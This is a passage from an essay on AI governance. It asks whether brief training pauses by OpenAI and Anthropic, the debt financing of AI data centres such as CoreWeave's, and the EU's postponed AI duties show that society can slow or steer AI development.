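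Investment of this kind protects existing AI services more than the development of more capable models. Data centres can run today's models as well as train new ones, so a pause on more capable models would leave much of the equipment earning money, while a ban on AI services would not. Heavy borrowing also makes the industry fragile. The extra interest that investors demanded for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose by more than five percentage points in three months. A loss of confidence among lenders could slow AI more than any law has, although the slowdown would not be deliberate.

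### Do a few weeks count?

In their pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic held back training runs and unreleased models, while their customers kept using the products already on sale. These pauses are therefore not evidence about whether society can control a technology once it is in wide use.

These attempts are evidence against the belief that competition makes any pause impossible. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped for 11 days while its rivals carried on, at what it called a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also held something back, made it safer and then allowed it, which Hanson says committees don't do. But OpenAI judged its own repairs and badly wanted to resume, so the more likely mistake, as with recombinant DNA, was ending the pause too soon.

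The pauses are also very short compared with the delay their supporters want. Gaining even one of Amodei's extra years would take nearly nine delays of six weeks, or 33 pauses of 11 days. A pause by one company also slows only that company. If two companies are level and one stops for six weeks, the world's most capable model may still arrive just as soon.

The EU's postponed duties would be a better test of the claim, because they apply to products people already rely on and to every company that sells those products in Europe. If the duties begin in December 2027 and employers change how they use AI to choose staff, the EU will have steered AI in the usual way, which is late and expensive. Another postponement would support the pessimists more than anything the laboratories did in 2026.
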